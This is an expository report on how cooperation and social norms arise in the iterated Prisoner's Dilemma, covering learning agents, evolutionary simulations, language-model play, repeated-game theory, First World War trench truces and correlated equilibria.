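Two fixed extorters defect against each other forever, because each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. It is therefore surprising that recent work on learning agents treats extortion as a route to cooperation.

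### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents on games of 100 rounds. In each round, each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. By Waltman and Kaymak's condition, memoryless Boltzmann agents would settle on defection with these payoffs, since 1 is less than 2.

Each agent was a small recurrent network that saw the entire game so far. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random between 0 and 1, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of partner it had.

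Learning therefore happened at two speeds. Training changed the network's weights between games. Within a game the weights stayed the same, but the network could adapt its next move using its memory of earlier ones, much as a language model adapts within its context. An agent could be a quick learner during a game and a slow, strategic one across games, without anyone assigning it those roles.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning, advantage actor-critic or A2C, in which the agent has no model of its partner. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, works in a way that Bob's designers would recognise. A network learns to predict the moves and payoffs of both players. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total payoff Q from each option. It then chooses with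 probabilities proportional to

p(move) × exp(0.01 × Q),

where p(move) is the network's prediction of what the agent itself would do.

The small factor of 0.01 makes this agent react much less than Bob to differences in points. If defection looks 10 points better than cooperation, the odds of defecting go up by only about a tenth, whereas Bob would have switched completely for a single point. The agent also has far more to learn from than Bob, who learned from one game and was already forgetting it. Its network first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, and each of the 30 training phases added another 20,000 games and kept the old ones.

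With either training method, the agents came to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart.

1. **Inferring the partner.** They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. Within a single game, it learned to work out which strategy it faced and to switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first one's habit of adapting, and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms. The predictive agent earned about 0.9 a round this way and the A2C agent about 1.25. Mutual cooperation would have paid 1, so the predictive agent took the larger share of a smaller total.
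3. **Mutual extortion.** They then let two trained extorters play and learn against each other. Each one's attempts to shape the other made the other more cooperative, first within games and then, as training picked this up, across them.

These agents still adapt, so in the third step they avoid the deadlock that occurs between fixed extorters. Each agent demands cooperation from the other and also gives in to the other's demands. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues had described the same sequence in 2025 for agents with assigned fast and slow roles.

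Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and in both the agents ended in mutual defection. In the first, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so the learners met only each other. An agent with only one kind of partner has no reason to learn to infer a partner's strategy, and an agent that does not adapt within a game cannot be pushed into cooperating. Weis and colleagues also replaced the predictive agents' initial training games with random moves, but the A2C agents, which lost only the fixed partners, ended in mutual defection too. In the second experiment, each game began with a description of the partner, either the five numbers for a fixed strategy or a marker for a fellow learner, so the agents no longer had to infer what kind of partner they faced.

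Taiji and Ikegami's two Bobs also met only each other, so their situation resembles the 2026 experiment without fixed strategies, which also failed. The later agents that cooperated had experience with a great many other partners. The payoff table probably doesn't explain the difference between cooperation and collapse, since it was the same throughout Weis and colleagues' experiments.

When Weis and colleagues repeated the third step with A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. They attribute this to unstable training. They also searched for good training settings separately for each A2C experiment, so it is unclear how much tuning cooperation needs. All the experiments used one small game and small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which already adapt in context and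 train on varied material, might learn to cooperate in the same way, but they did not train any.

### Selection instead of training

Cooperation emerges in evolutionary simulations without any agent learning. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), individuals play repeated games with strategies that mutate at random, and they tend to copy others who score better. When populations of 1,000 mutated frequently, strategies that remember one or two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The successful two-round strategies never defected first and could forgive. One-round strategies failed, however, if their responses had to be deterministic.

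*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a similar result for a trained strategy. The strategy has a two-round memory and plays 20-round games with the standard payoffs. Adding it to a group of seven well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat, raised the average payoff of all seven.

Longer memories also allow strategies to use their moves to recognise each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies in a simulated evolving population of constant size. They also trained new strategies to do well in it. Some of these evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which a strategy recognises copies of itself. The strategies that were best at taking over other populations had trained for total payoff, while those that were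 best at resisting invaders used handshakes. The Southampton team had programmed such a code by hand in 2004, but here it evolved using only the moves of cooperation and defection. This is some evidence that signals can emerge even in the unchanged game, although this one works only between identical copies and serves to exclude all other strategies.

In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) give agents the ability to recognise opponents from the start. Each agent's willingness to cooperate can vary with the opponent, for instance with its appearance or patterns of behaviour. High levels of cooperation can then evolve without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity, as long as individuals recognise their opponents consistently over several encounters.

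The work began when Feigel found that the small populations of neural networks he was evolving always became cooperative, and he had no idea why, Morozov told Nautilus in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). (The interview calls him "Alex Hagel" at this point.) The two then looked for the simplest model that would behave the same way. In their model, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 20 while its victim loses 10. These payoffs are ten times those in Weis and colleagues' table. If each individual uses one probability of cooperating with all opponents, the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. If the probability can depend on the opponent's group, groups emerge that cooperate among themselves and defect on certain others.

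This helps because members of a group that cooperates internally earn 10 from each other, and an outsider whom they recognise cannot collect 20 from them. A cheat who looks like a member is a harder case. Morozov mentions such deception, in which individuals hide or blur their recognisable features, as a subject for future research.

Accounts differ somewhat on how stable the cooperation is. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026), an article for supporters of Feigel's university, calls it remarkably resilient and says that it evolved consistently. But the article also shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations, one of which becomes cooperative while the other collapses. According to Morozov, a dominant group brings a period of calm until a new mutant undermines it, and another group takes over after a chaotic transition. If members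 of the dominant group happen not to cooperate with each other, the whole population eventually fails.

Recognition seems to have opposite effects in the two studies from 2026. It makes cooperation possible for Morozov and Feigel's agents, while Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they learned who their partners were. But the two kinds of information have different uses. In Morozov and Feigel's evolving population, an individual that recognises its opponents can cooperate only with those that cooperate back. Weis and colleagues' agents could already respond to what a partner did. A label identifying the partner meant they no longer had to adapt during the game, which removed the weakness that had let them push each other into cooperating.

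### Players that have read about the game

Large language models need separate treatment because their training text includes decades of writing on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Axelrod's tournaments and tit-for-tat. When such a model returns cooperation for cooperation, it may be reproducing a strategy from that text rather than discovering one.

The broadest comparison so far is that of Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of which ran for ten rounds. The models exchanged no messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, stated the number of rounds, listed the moves so far and asked for a choice between two options with neutral letters such as J and F. The models behaved much alike in coordination games and very differently in games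 of cooperation:

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did the reverse of tit-for-tat. It cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2 per cent of the time after its partner defected. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

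Cooperation also changed between generations, in different directions. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, while that of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Size may explain part of that fall, because within the GPT-4.1 generation the rate was 38.5 per cent for Mini and 15.1 per cent for the smaller Nano. The rate was back up to 48.4 per cent with the larger GPT-5.4.

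Affonso sometimes labels the cooperation figures as rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they appear to pool ten games, only four of which are versions of it. The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and a set of fixed strategies, while nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models, which were in the first group, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its leading models, in the second, about 70 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents, since a model that reciprocates will cooperate less if more of its partners defect.

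The last round is more revealing, since no one can punish a defection there. Human players cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to round nine and then dropped to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100 per cent and was still at 56.9 per cent in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but also allows that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Opus's response rates favour the second explanation. It cooperates 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defects, so it would cooperate in about 57 per cent of final rounds if about three-fifths of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. A player that valued cooperation for its own sake would presumably not drop it so readily after a single defection.

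The explanations that the models wrote before choosing are strong evidence of recall. The prompts offered only "Option J" and "Option F", but the models had recognised the game: GPT-5 Nano described defection as the dominant strategy in one sample answer, and the Gemini 3 models switched to words like "defect" in the last round. Affonso thinks that the models' strategic competence comes from the text they all trained on and their cooperativeness from each developer's later training, though the comparison cannot establish either cause. If so, both were in place before the first round. Affonso planned cover stories to disguise the game, which would have helped to separate recall from reasoning, but did not run them at scale.

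### Strategy or norm

Learners that model their partners can cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictive agents of 2026 do what Bob did, but with more experience and smaller steps, and they end up cooperating where Bob defected. So the collapse of 1998 does not happen to every learner that models its partner. Taiji and Ikegami's claim about social norms is harder to overturn, because a norm requires more than cooperation.

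Weis and colleagues' agents constantly meet new partners, which should be a good test of whether they apply a shared rule to strangers. Instead, they opportunistically play best replies. Partway through training, an agent that had identified its partner as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat mostly defected, however willing the partner was to cooperate. With fellow learners, its attempts at extortion led to cooperation. Morozov and Feigel's groups come closer to sharing a rule, since their members treat one another alike and treat outsiders differently, but they inherit this behavior rather than learn it from each other.

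Different outcomes were possible. Some A2C pairs fell back into defection, one of Steigman's two populations collapsed, and changing the learning rate was enough to reverse the outcome for Waltman and Kaymak's agents. None of these studies lets a bystander punish a defector in someone else's game. Affonso's 38 games include one about third-party punishment, but it is a separate game with its own payoffs.

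Weis and colleagues' agents cooperate because of what they infer about a partner from its moves. This makes them a more capable version of Bob, and it meets at most the empirical half of Bicchieri's condition on expectations, which concerns what others will do. A small recurrent network that receives only moves and payoffs cannot learn what others think it ought to do. A language model could read this in its prompt, but Affonso's prompts contained the rules, the history and the question, and nothing about what anyone else approved of.

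## What one repeated payoff table can and cannot express

Some learners cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and others do not, so the game permits both. Game theorists can work out exactly which outcomes it permits without simulating any learners. Those outcomes depend on how likely the players are to meet again.

If the game continues with probability δ after every round, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds if δ is 0.9. The same formulas describe an endless game in which players weight each round δ times as much as the one before.

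### When cooperation is stable

Consider two players who cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM. With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who keeps cooperating expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

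3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, δ ≥ 1/2.

GRIM can sustain cooperation if the game lasts at least two rounds on average. For other payoffs, the probability of another round must be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

Tit-for-tat is more lenient and needs a longer game to deter defection. A player can defect against it, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gains T − R = 2 points by defecting and loses R − S = 3 points one round later. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average. Other ways of defecting against tit-for-tat are no harder to deter.

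The fraction (T − R)/(R − S) is also the sensitivity k that a player needs before Bicchieri's norm turns a single round into a coordination game. It appears in both cases because her norm-follower gives weight k to the victim's loss, and a player who cheats tit-for-tat suffers that same loss one round later, with weight δ. Repetition and a norm can therefore have the same effect on the decision to cheat, which makes it hard to tell from the moves alone which of them is making a player cooperate.

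A tit-for-tat player also threatens a punishment that it would do better not to carry out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the victim can retaliate and start a run of alternating defections, or forgive the mistake and get 3 every round. Forgiving is better whenever δ is above 2/3. So when the game is long enough for tit-for-tat to deter cheating, the victim also does better to forgive. GRIM does not have this problem, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect forever.

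### A surplus of equilibria

Repetition allows far more than these two strategies. According to the folk theorem, which several game theorists proved in the early 1950s, the players can reach almost any division of the gains. For this game, García and van Veelen (2018) state in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* that if δ is large enough, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the mutual-defection payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, the players follow some pattern of moves, and any departure from it sets off permanent defection.

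The pattern need not be fair. Suppose B always cooperates while A alternates between cooperating and defecting. A then averages 4 points a round and B only 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point B would get from mutual defection. If A would respond to any defection by B with permanent defection, and δ is 0.85 or higher, B does best to keep cooperating. Alice and Bob's collaboration in the 1998 simulation was similarly lopsided while it lasted.

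The players' difficulty is easiest to see if they may choose only between tit-for-tat and permanent defection, once, for the whole game. With δ = 0.9, their expected totals are:

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms: Repeated Interactions, Punishment, and Context Dependence*, credit the observation to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Theorists who would rather study the Stag Hunt than the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore find a Stag Hunt inside the repeated game. Choosing tit-for-tat carries only a small risk, since it is the better choice if there is even a 1 in 17 chance that the other player has chosen it too. But a player who is sure of meeting a defector should defect.

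The repeated game has far too many stable outcomes, so the objection that it is too poor for norms needs some care. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* describes choosing among the possible arrangements as the fundamental problem that members of any society face. Having so many equilibria also makes the theory bad at prediction. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (2018) also criticizes the theory for being insensitive to whether the players can communicate. If talk makes people more likely to cooperate, a list of equilibria will not show it, because cooperation was already on the list.

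### Why no strategy is safe

Biologists often apply a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone in a population uses it, natural selection removes any rare mutant. This requires the mutant to score less against the common strategy than that strategy scores against itself or, if those scores are equal, to score less against other mutants than the common strategy scores against mutants. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

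Tit-for-tat illustrates the problem. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a mutant that always cooperates earns the same as everyone else, because nobody ever defects. Selection therefore doesn't affect its numbers, which can drift upwards by chance. Once these unconditional cooperators are common enough, permanent defectors can invade by exploiting them. With the customary payoffs and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 4/9 of the population. Bob had trouble telling unconditional cooperators from tit-for-tat players for the same reason.

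García and van Veelen report that every Nash equilibrium of the game can be upset in this way, with a harmless mutant making it possible for a harmful one to invade. Evolving populations therefore move between equilibria with more and less cooperation, and their simulations match the theory. They argue that more sophisticated strategies would not stop this, and that how mutations explore the possible strategies matters more for the level of cooperation. Their result concerns populations with no limit on the strategies that can appear, so it does not directly apply to two learners such as the Bobs. But it makes a lasting norm less likely to result from sophisticated strategies alone.

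Occasional mistakes make it possible for a pure strategy to be evolutionarily stable. If players sometimes make the wrong move, every sequence of moves will occur now and then, and strategies that would otherwise play identically earn different payoffs. Boyd's follow-up paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat fails this condition because it retaliates after some histories where forgiving would be the better response. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, mention two strategies that can meet it: "contrite" tit-for-tat, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. They add that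 many other fairly simple strategies also qualify, so players still have many stable strategies to choose from.

Which strategy prevails also depends on where a population starts. Binmore (1998) summarizes the evidence on tit-for-tat in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*. When Axelrod let his 63 tournament entries evolve, tit-for-tat ended up as the most common strategy from five of six starting mixtures. The economist Bruce Linster later tried the full range of mixtures, and tit-for-tat finished first only about a quarter of the time. Even in the run that made it famous, it made up little more than a sixth of the final population. When Linster started with all strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play, GRIM, which never forgives a defection, usually made up more than half the population. So a different rule could have arisen, which is one requirement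 for a convention.

### A norm as a way of choosing

For Binmore, a social norm is a device that selects one of the many equilibria of a repeated game. People drive on the left in Japan and on the right in France, and each practice is stable once it is widespread. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises his larger theory in three steps. First, lasting social arrangements have to be equilibria. Second, efficient equilibria tend to spread through competition between groups and cultural transmission. Third, fairness norms select among these efficient equilibria.

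In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the three steps lead almost directly to mutual cooperation. The unequal arrangement between A and B is stable. It is also efficient, because B's payoff cannot rise above 1.5 points without lowering A's, so only fairness rules it out.

Bicchieri's norm changes how players value the outcomes of a single round, while Binmore's leaves those values alone and determines which equilibrium of the repeated game the players expect. One could try to combine the two by letting her norm change the payoffs of each round and his select among the resulting equilibria. Grose and Paternotte doubt that this works, because the two accounts treat punishment differently. For Bicchieri, fear of punishment is among the reasons people come to prefer following a norm. In a repeated game, punishment is just another move made in response to what the partner did last.

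With only two players, the victim's own retaliation is the only possible penalty. Binmore describes a version with three players, in which two play the Prisoner's Dilemma in each period while the third watches. A player who cheats can then expect the next partner to defect, even if that partner was only a bystander. Each match has the same payoff table as before, so the absence of punishment by bystanders is a limitation of having only two players.

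The standard payoffs also leave little to convention. Two players who want to share the gains equally and waste nothing have only one way to do so, which is to both cooperate in every round. Only the response to a breach remains open. GRIM, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift call for different responses, but all three produce unbroken cooperation when nobody makes a mistake, so two players could disagree about the proper penalty without finding out.

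### Changing one number

If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player still gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection. But the players can now do better than steady cooperation by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Each then gets 8 and 0 alternately, an average of 4 per round.

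Turn-taking is also easier to sustain. Suppose that any departure from the agreed pattern brings permanent defection. Steady cooperation now needs δ ≥ 5/7, because the temptation is so much larger. Under turn-taking, the only player with a reason to cheat is the one whose turn it is to get nothing. Cheating turns that 0 into a 1, at the cost of all future turns. The player will refrain if

8δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, that is, δ ≥ 1/7.

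The players need to settle who goes first, and each prefers to go first. With δ = 0.9, the player who takes the first 8 expects a total of about 42 points and the other about 38. Both prefer either order to steady cooperation, which brings each only 30. If both insist on going first, both defect and get 1 each for that round, and if both give way, they get 3 each. The situation is much like Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

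How much is such a rule worth? Players without one can randomise. If each cooperates with probability p, independently of the other, each expects

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p²

points a round. The best value of p is 3/4, which yields 3.25. This beats steady cooperation, so even uncoordinated players can do better than by always cooperating, provided that both stick to the agreed odds. The other 0.75 points a round are out of reach without a way of coordinating their turns.

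Two players who expect to stay together can solve this by choosing at random until their moves happen to differ, then alternating. In a population where people keep meeting strangers, every new pair would have to repeat this process unless they shared a rule, such as letting the older player go first. Such a rule would satisfy the main conditions in Lewis's definition of a convention, since each player would want to follow it if the others did, and "younger first" would have worked equally well. Both players must also be able to observe whatever the rule depends on, so shared signals become useful.

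Players may still prefer the simpler solution, mutual cooperation. *Compromise or Alternation*, an experimental study of coordination between people with conflicting preferences, describes a compromise option as a way to coordinate that puts fairness first. Mutual cooperation could be such a compromise in the game with T = 8. It treats both players alike in every round and nobody has to go first, but each player earns an average of one point a round less than by alternating.

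The usual condition 2R > T + S ensures that mutual cooperation yields a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. This simplifies the analysis, but it also excludes the versions of the game in which players most need a convention. If conventions rarely appear in studies of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, this restriction is part of the reason.

### Truces in the trenches

The most famous attempt to find the repeated game in real life concerns the Western Front in the First World War. Opposing units there often reached informal truces, although senior commanders constantly pressed them to fight. Some held their fire entirely, others only at mealtimes or in places that both sides recognised as safe. Ashworth's 1980 history reconstructed this "live-and-let-live" system from letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Axelrod drew on this history for a chapter of his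 1984 book, which treated the two sides as players in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with restraint as cooperation.

Much of what happened in the trench truces fits the repeated game. Soldiers answered breaches of a truce with limited retaliation. They showed what they could do if provoked, for instance by firing accurately at a harmless barn. Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who began it. Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches, and a battalion could not fake a raid because it had to produce either prisoners or casualties. Each raid brought real retaliation, and restraint no longer kept soldiers safe.

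Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, accept most of these facts but reject the explanation. Soldiers typically retaliated about three times as strongly as the original breach, whereas tit-for-tat prescribes one for one. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never breach a truce, but breaches were common, and the soldiers had to develop ways of stopping the cycles of revenge that followed. The truces also became rituals with their own moral force, which made them much sturdier. Axelrod conceded this, and suggested that the easiest way to model the new ethics would be to change the players' payoffs. Bicchieri's utility function does roughly that, but the result is no longer the original payoff table.

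Ashworth estimates that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He explains why some units kept truces and others fought largely by their attitudes and incentives, with truces arising overwhelmingly between non-elite units. The repeated game cannot explain this difference, because both truce and war are equilibria. Binmore makes the related objection that the two sides began by shooting at each other, so a strategy that starts by cooperating assumes what needs to be explained.

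The two-player table also treats each army as a single player, so it omits the relations within each side. Infantry who wanted the enemy's guns to stop would persuade their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press their own gunners to hold fire. This worked better than shelling the enemy's guns, which were hard to reach. Each army also had to restrain individual hotheads. These internal relations matter for the study of norms because they gave soldiers other than the victim of a breach a chance to respond to it.

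The truces look more like norms than anything the simulated players produced, judged by the questions this report uses to sort experiments. Newcomers learned the rules from people who already followed them, the rules varied from place to place, and soldiers thought it wrong to break them. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that the model leaves out this moral side of the truces.

The repeated game can partly represent the severity of retaliation through its length. A player has only two moves and cannot defect three times as hard, but two players can agree that a breach will bring three rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. A cheat then gains 2 points and loses 2 in each of the next three rounds, so cheating brings no net gain if δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.54. Two rounds of punishment would require δ ≥ 0.62, and one round would never be enough. Three rounds therefore sustain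 the truce nearly as well as permanent retaliation, whose threshold is 0.50. This is a reason to retaliate more than once and then stop, but it doesn't show that any soldier reasoned this way or explain why the local custom was three and not four.

Northcott and Alexandrova answer this sort of defence too. Ashworth's soldiers understood that restraint depended on reciprocity, and many of them foresaw that raids would ruin it. One wrote a short story in which British troops, under orders to raid, visit the German trench and offer money and a stray pet dog for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans decline, but hand over a dead comrade to satisfy headquarters in return for a decent burial. A theorist would have little to teach this soldier, and a game with two moves and no communication cannot represent the bargaining he imagined.

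Axelrod's model seems to fail as an explanation of the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova also looked for better examples and found few. In biology, Leimar and McNamara similarly doubt that the repeated game matches interactions that typically occur in nature. The model is still useful in a more limited way, because it shows that reciprocity *can* hold a truce together without friendship or a written agreement, and how long the relationship must last for that to work. Historians have to determine whether reciprocity did so on a given stretch of the front.

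### Incentives fixed in advance

Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), some of them at the AI company DeepMind, make a different criticism. Presenting their paper *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, they call game theory "a deeply opinionated modeling language". Everything in it must be expressed as a payoff, so the modeller has to know or assume in advance how the players' actions combine to produce incentives. They grant that this has worked well for competition between a few large firms and for Cold War diplomacy, but it works badly for something like a shared fishery, where nobody fully understands how individual choices and the environment interact. They prefer simulated worlds, in which agents learn the consequences of their actions by trial and error.

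A norm may concern an action that the modeller never thought to include in the payoff table. Players who can only cooperate or defect, for example, cannot develop a rule about mealtimes. The designer of a simulated world must still decide what earns a reward and how quickly resources grow back, but does not have to work out the payoffs that result. That can be a drawback, because a misjudged incentive is harder to find in a program than in a table of four numbers.

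A small table also allows exact answers. One can work out on paper that raising T to 8 makes turn-taking stable for δ of 1/7 or more, and if that looks wrong, one can see which assumption is responsible. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) characterises the most likely results of evolution across all symmetric two-player, two-move games, for strategies that remember one round, which nobody could do for all possible simulated worlds.

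Binmore's experience suggests why such checks are useful. He and two colleagues simulated the evolution of behaviour in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. They ran half a million simulations and found that ten decimal places were too few, so they used fifteen. Small disturbances could divert the process or greatly slow it. Binmore concludes that a few runs of a simulation prove very little unless theory guides the tests. The same caution applies to the two Bobs' collapse after 210 rounds.

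### Partners who act apart

The biologist Ronald Noë objects to cooperation experiments in which each partner must choose without seeing what the other is doing, as the Prisoner's Dilemma requires by definition. Animals working together can often watch each other and adjust as they go.

Leimar and McNamara review some rat experiments that fit this objection. In some, pairs of rats learned to take turns sitting on a platform, which let the other rat feed without getting a shock. In others, designed to match a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rats commonly ended up not cooperating much of the time. But the two kinds of experiment differ in their rewards as well as in what the animals can coordinate, so they do not show that acting apart prevents cooperation.

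*Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* uses evolutionary simulations to vary what players can see while keeping each game's payoffs fixed. Each player has some probability of seeing the other's current move before choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations became noticeably less stable once that probability reached 0.4, because a predictable strategy can be replaced by the best response to it. In a coordination game, populations became more stable instead, and a strategy of leading and following became evolutionarily stable when moves were highly visible. Letting players see each other's moves therefore does not help in every game, which would be hard to show in an experiment that also changed the rewards.

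Keeping the game fixed also lets researchers compare strategies from different decades. Knight's group, for example, entered tit-for-tat and newly trained strategies in one contest of 164 entrants. The fairness of such a contest depends on which strategies are entered, as Linster's varying results for tit-for-tat show. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* therefore proposes principles for choosing them, starting with the principle that they should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. By that standard, the familiar trio of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection is a questionable starting point, because only tit-for-tat requires memory.

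## Shared signals and conventions

Players who want to take turns can let age decide who goes first, but a coin toss, a traffic light or the day of the week would work just as well. Game theorists study such arrangements using the correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

Imagine a device that picks a pair of moves at random and tells each player only their own part. Both players know how likely each pair is. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, whatever their instruction, as long as the other player obeys. In symbols, for every instruction a that a player might receive and every alternative b,

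Σ p(a, o) × [u(a, o) − u(b, o)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the other player's possible instructions o, p(a, o) is the probability of the pair, and u is the player's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two players' instructions are independent.

### No signal helps in a single round

Suppose the device tells A to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let q be the chance that B cooperates, given that A has this instruction. Obeying earns A 3q points on average. Defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q more. So A gains at least 1 point on average by disobeying, whatever B does and however the device works. The same is true for B, so the only correlated equilibrium is for the device always to tell both to defect.

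Chicken is different. Take two drivers approaching a crossing, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the device chooses stop/stop, stop/go and go/stop with probability 1/3 each, and never go/go, neither player gains by disobeying it, so this is a correlated equilibrium. When it signals A to go, it has signaled B to stop, so A gets 4 by going and 3 by stopping. When it signals A to stop, B is equally likely to stop or go, so A averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 by stopping and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 by going. Lowering the probability of stop/stop to 0.3 and splitting the rest equally between the other two outcomes breaks this tie. After a stop signal, A then averages 1.92 by stopping and 1.85 by going.

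With the original device, each driver averages (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.67 points. Without a signal, the drivers can play the mixed equilibrium, in which each stops half the time, but they then crash in one round out of four and average 2 points. An ordinary traffic light that always stops exactly one of them gives each an average of 2.5. The device does better because both drivers sometimes stop, which requires secrecy because A would go if A knew that B was going to stop.

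Real traffic lights also have a moment when both roads have a red light, because cars cannot stop instantly. Lahno uses this to show that the actions a traffic rule prescribes need not form an equilibrium of the original game. A driver who knew that the other road had a red light would do better to go. But a driver at a red light can't tell whether the other road has red or green, and in Lahno's example waiting is the better choice as long as the all-red phase is no more likely than a green light for the other road.

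### Signals when the dilemma repeats

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, an instruction to cooperate can be worth following, because a player who disobeys may lose the other's future cooperation. With the customary payoffs, such instructions add little for two players who want equal shares, since they can cooperate every time. Instructions are more useful when the temptation payoff is 8, because the players then do best by taking turns to defect and have to settle who goes first.

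Suppose a public coin toss before each round decides who defects and who cooperates, and any disobedience brings permanent defection. Each player expects 4 points a round. The loser of a toss gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so obeying is at least as good if

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ 1/4,

where δ is again the probability of another round. Strict alternation needed only δ ≥ 1/7, because a player who gets nothing this time is sure of 8 next time, whereas the loser of one toss may lose the next one too. Two players who want to be fair from the start can toss the coin once, to decide who goes first, and then alternate.

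After that first toss, they can work out whose turn it is from their own past moves. Lahno gives a similar rule for Battle of the Sexes: a couple who met at the gym last time go to the cinema this time. So a long-standing pair, unlike two strangers, can often do without an outside signal.

### Norms as choreographers

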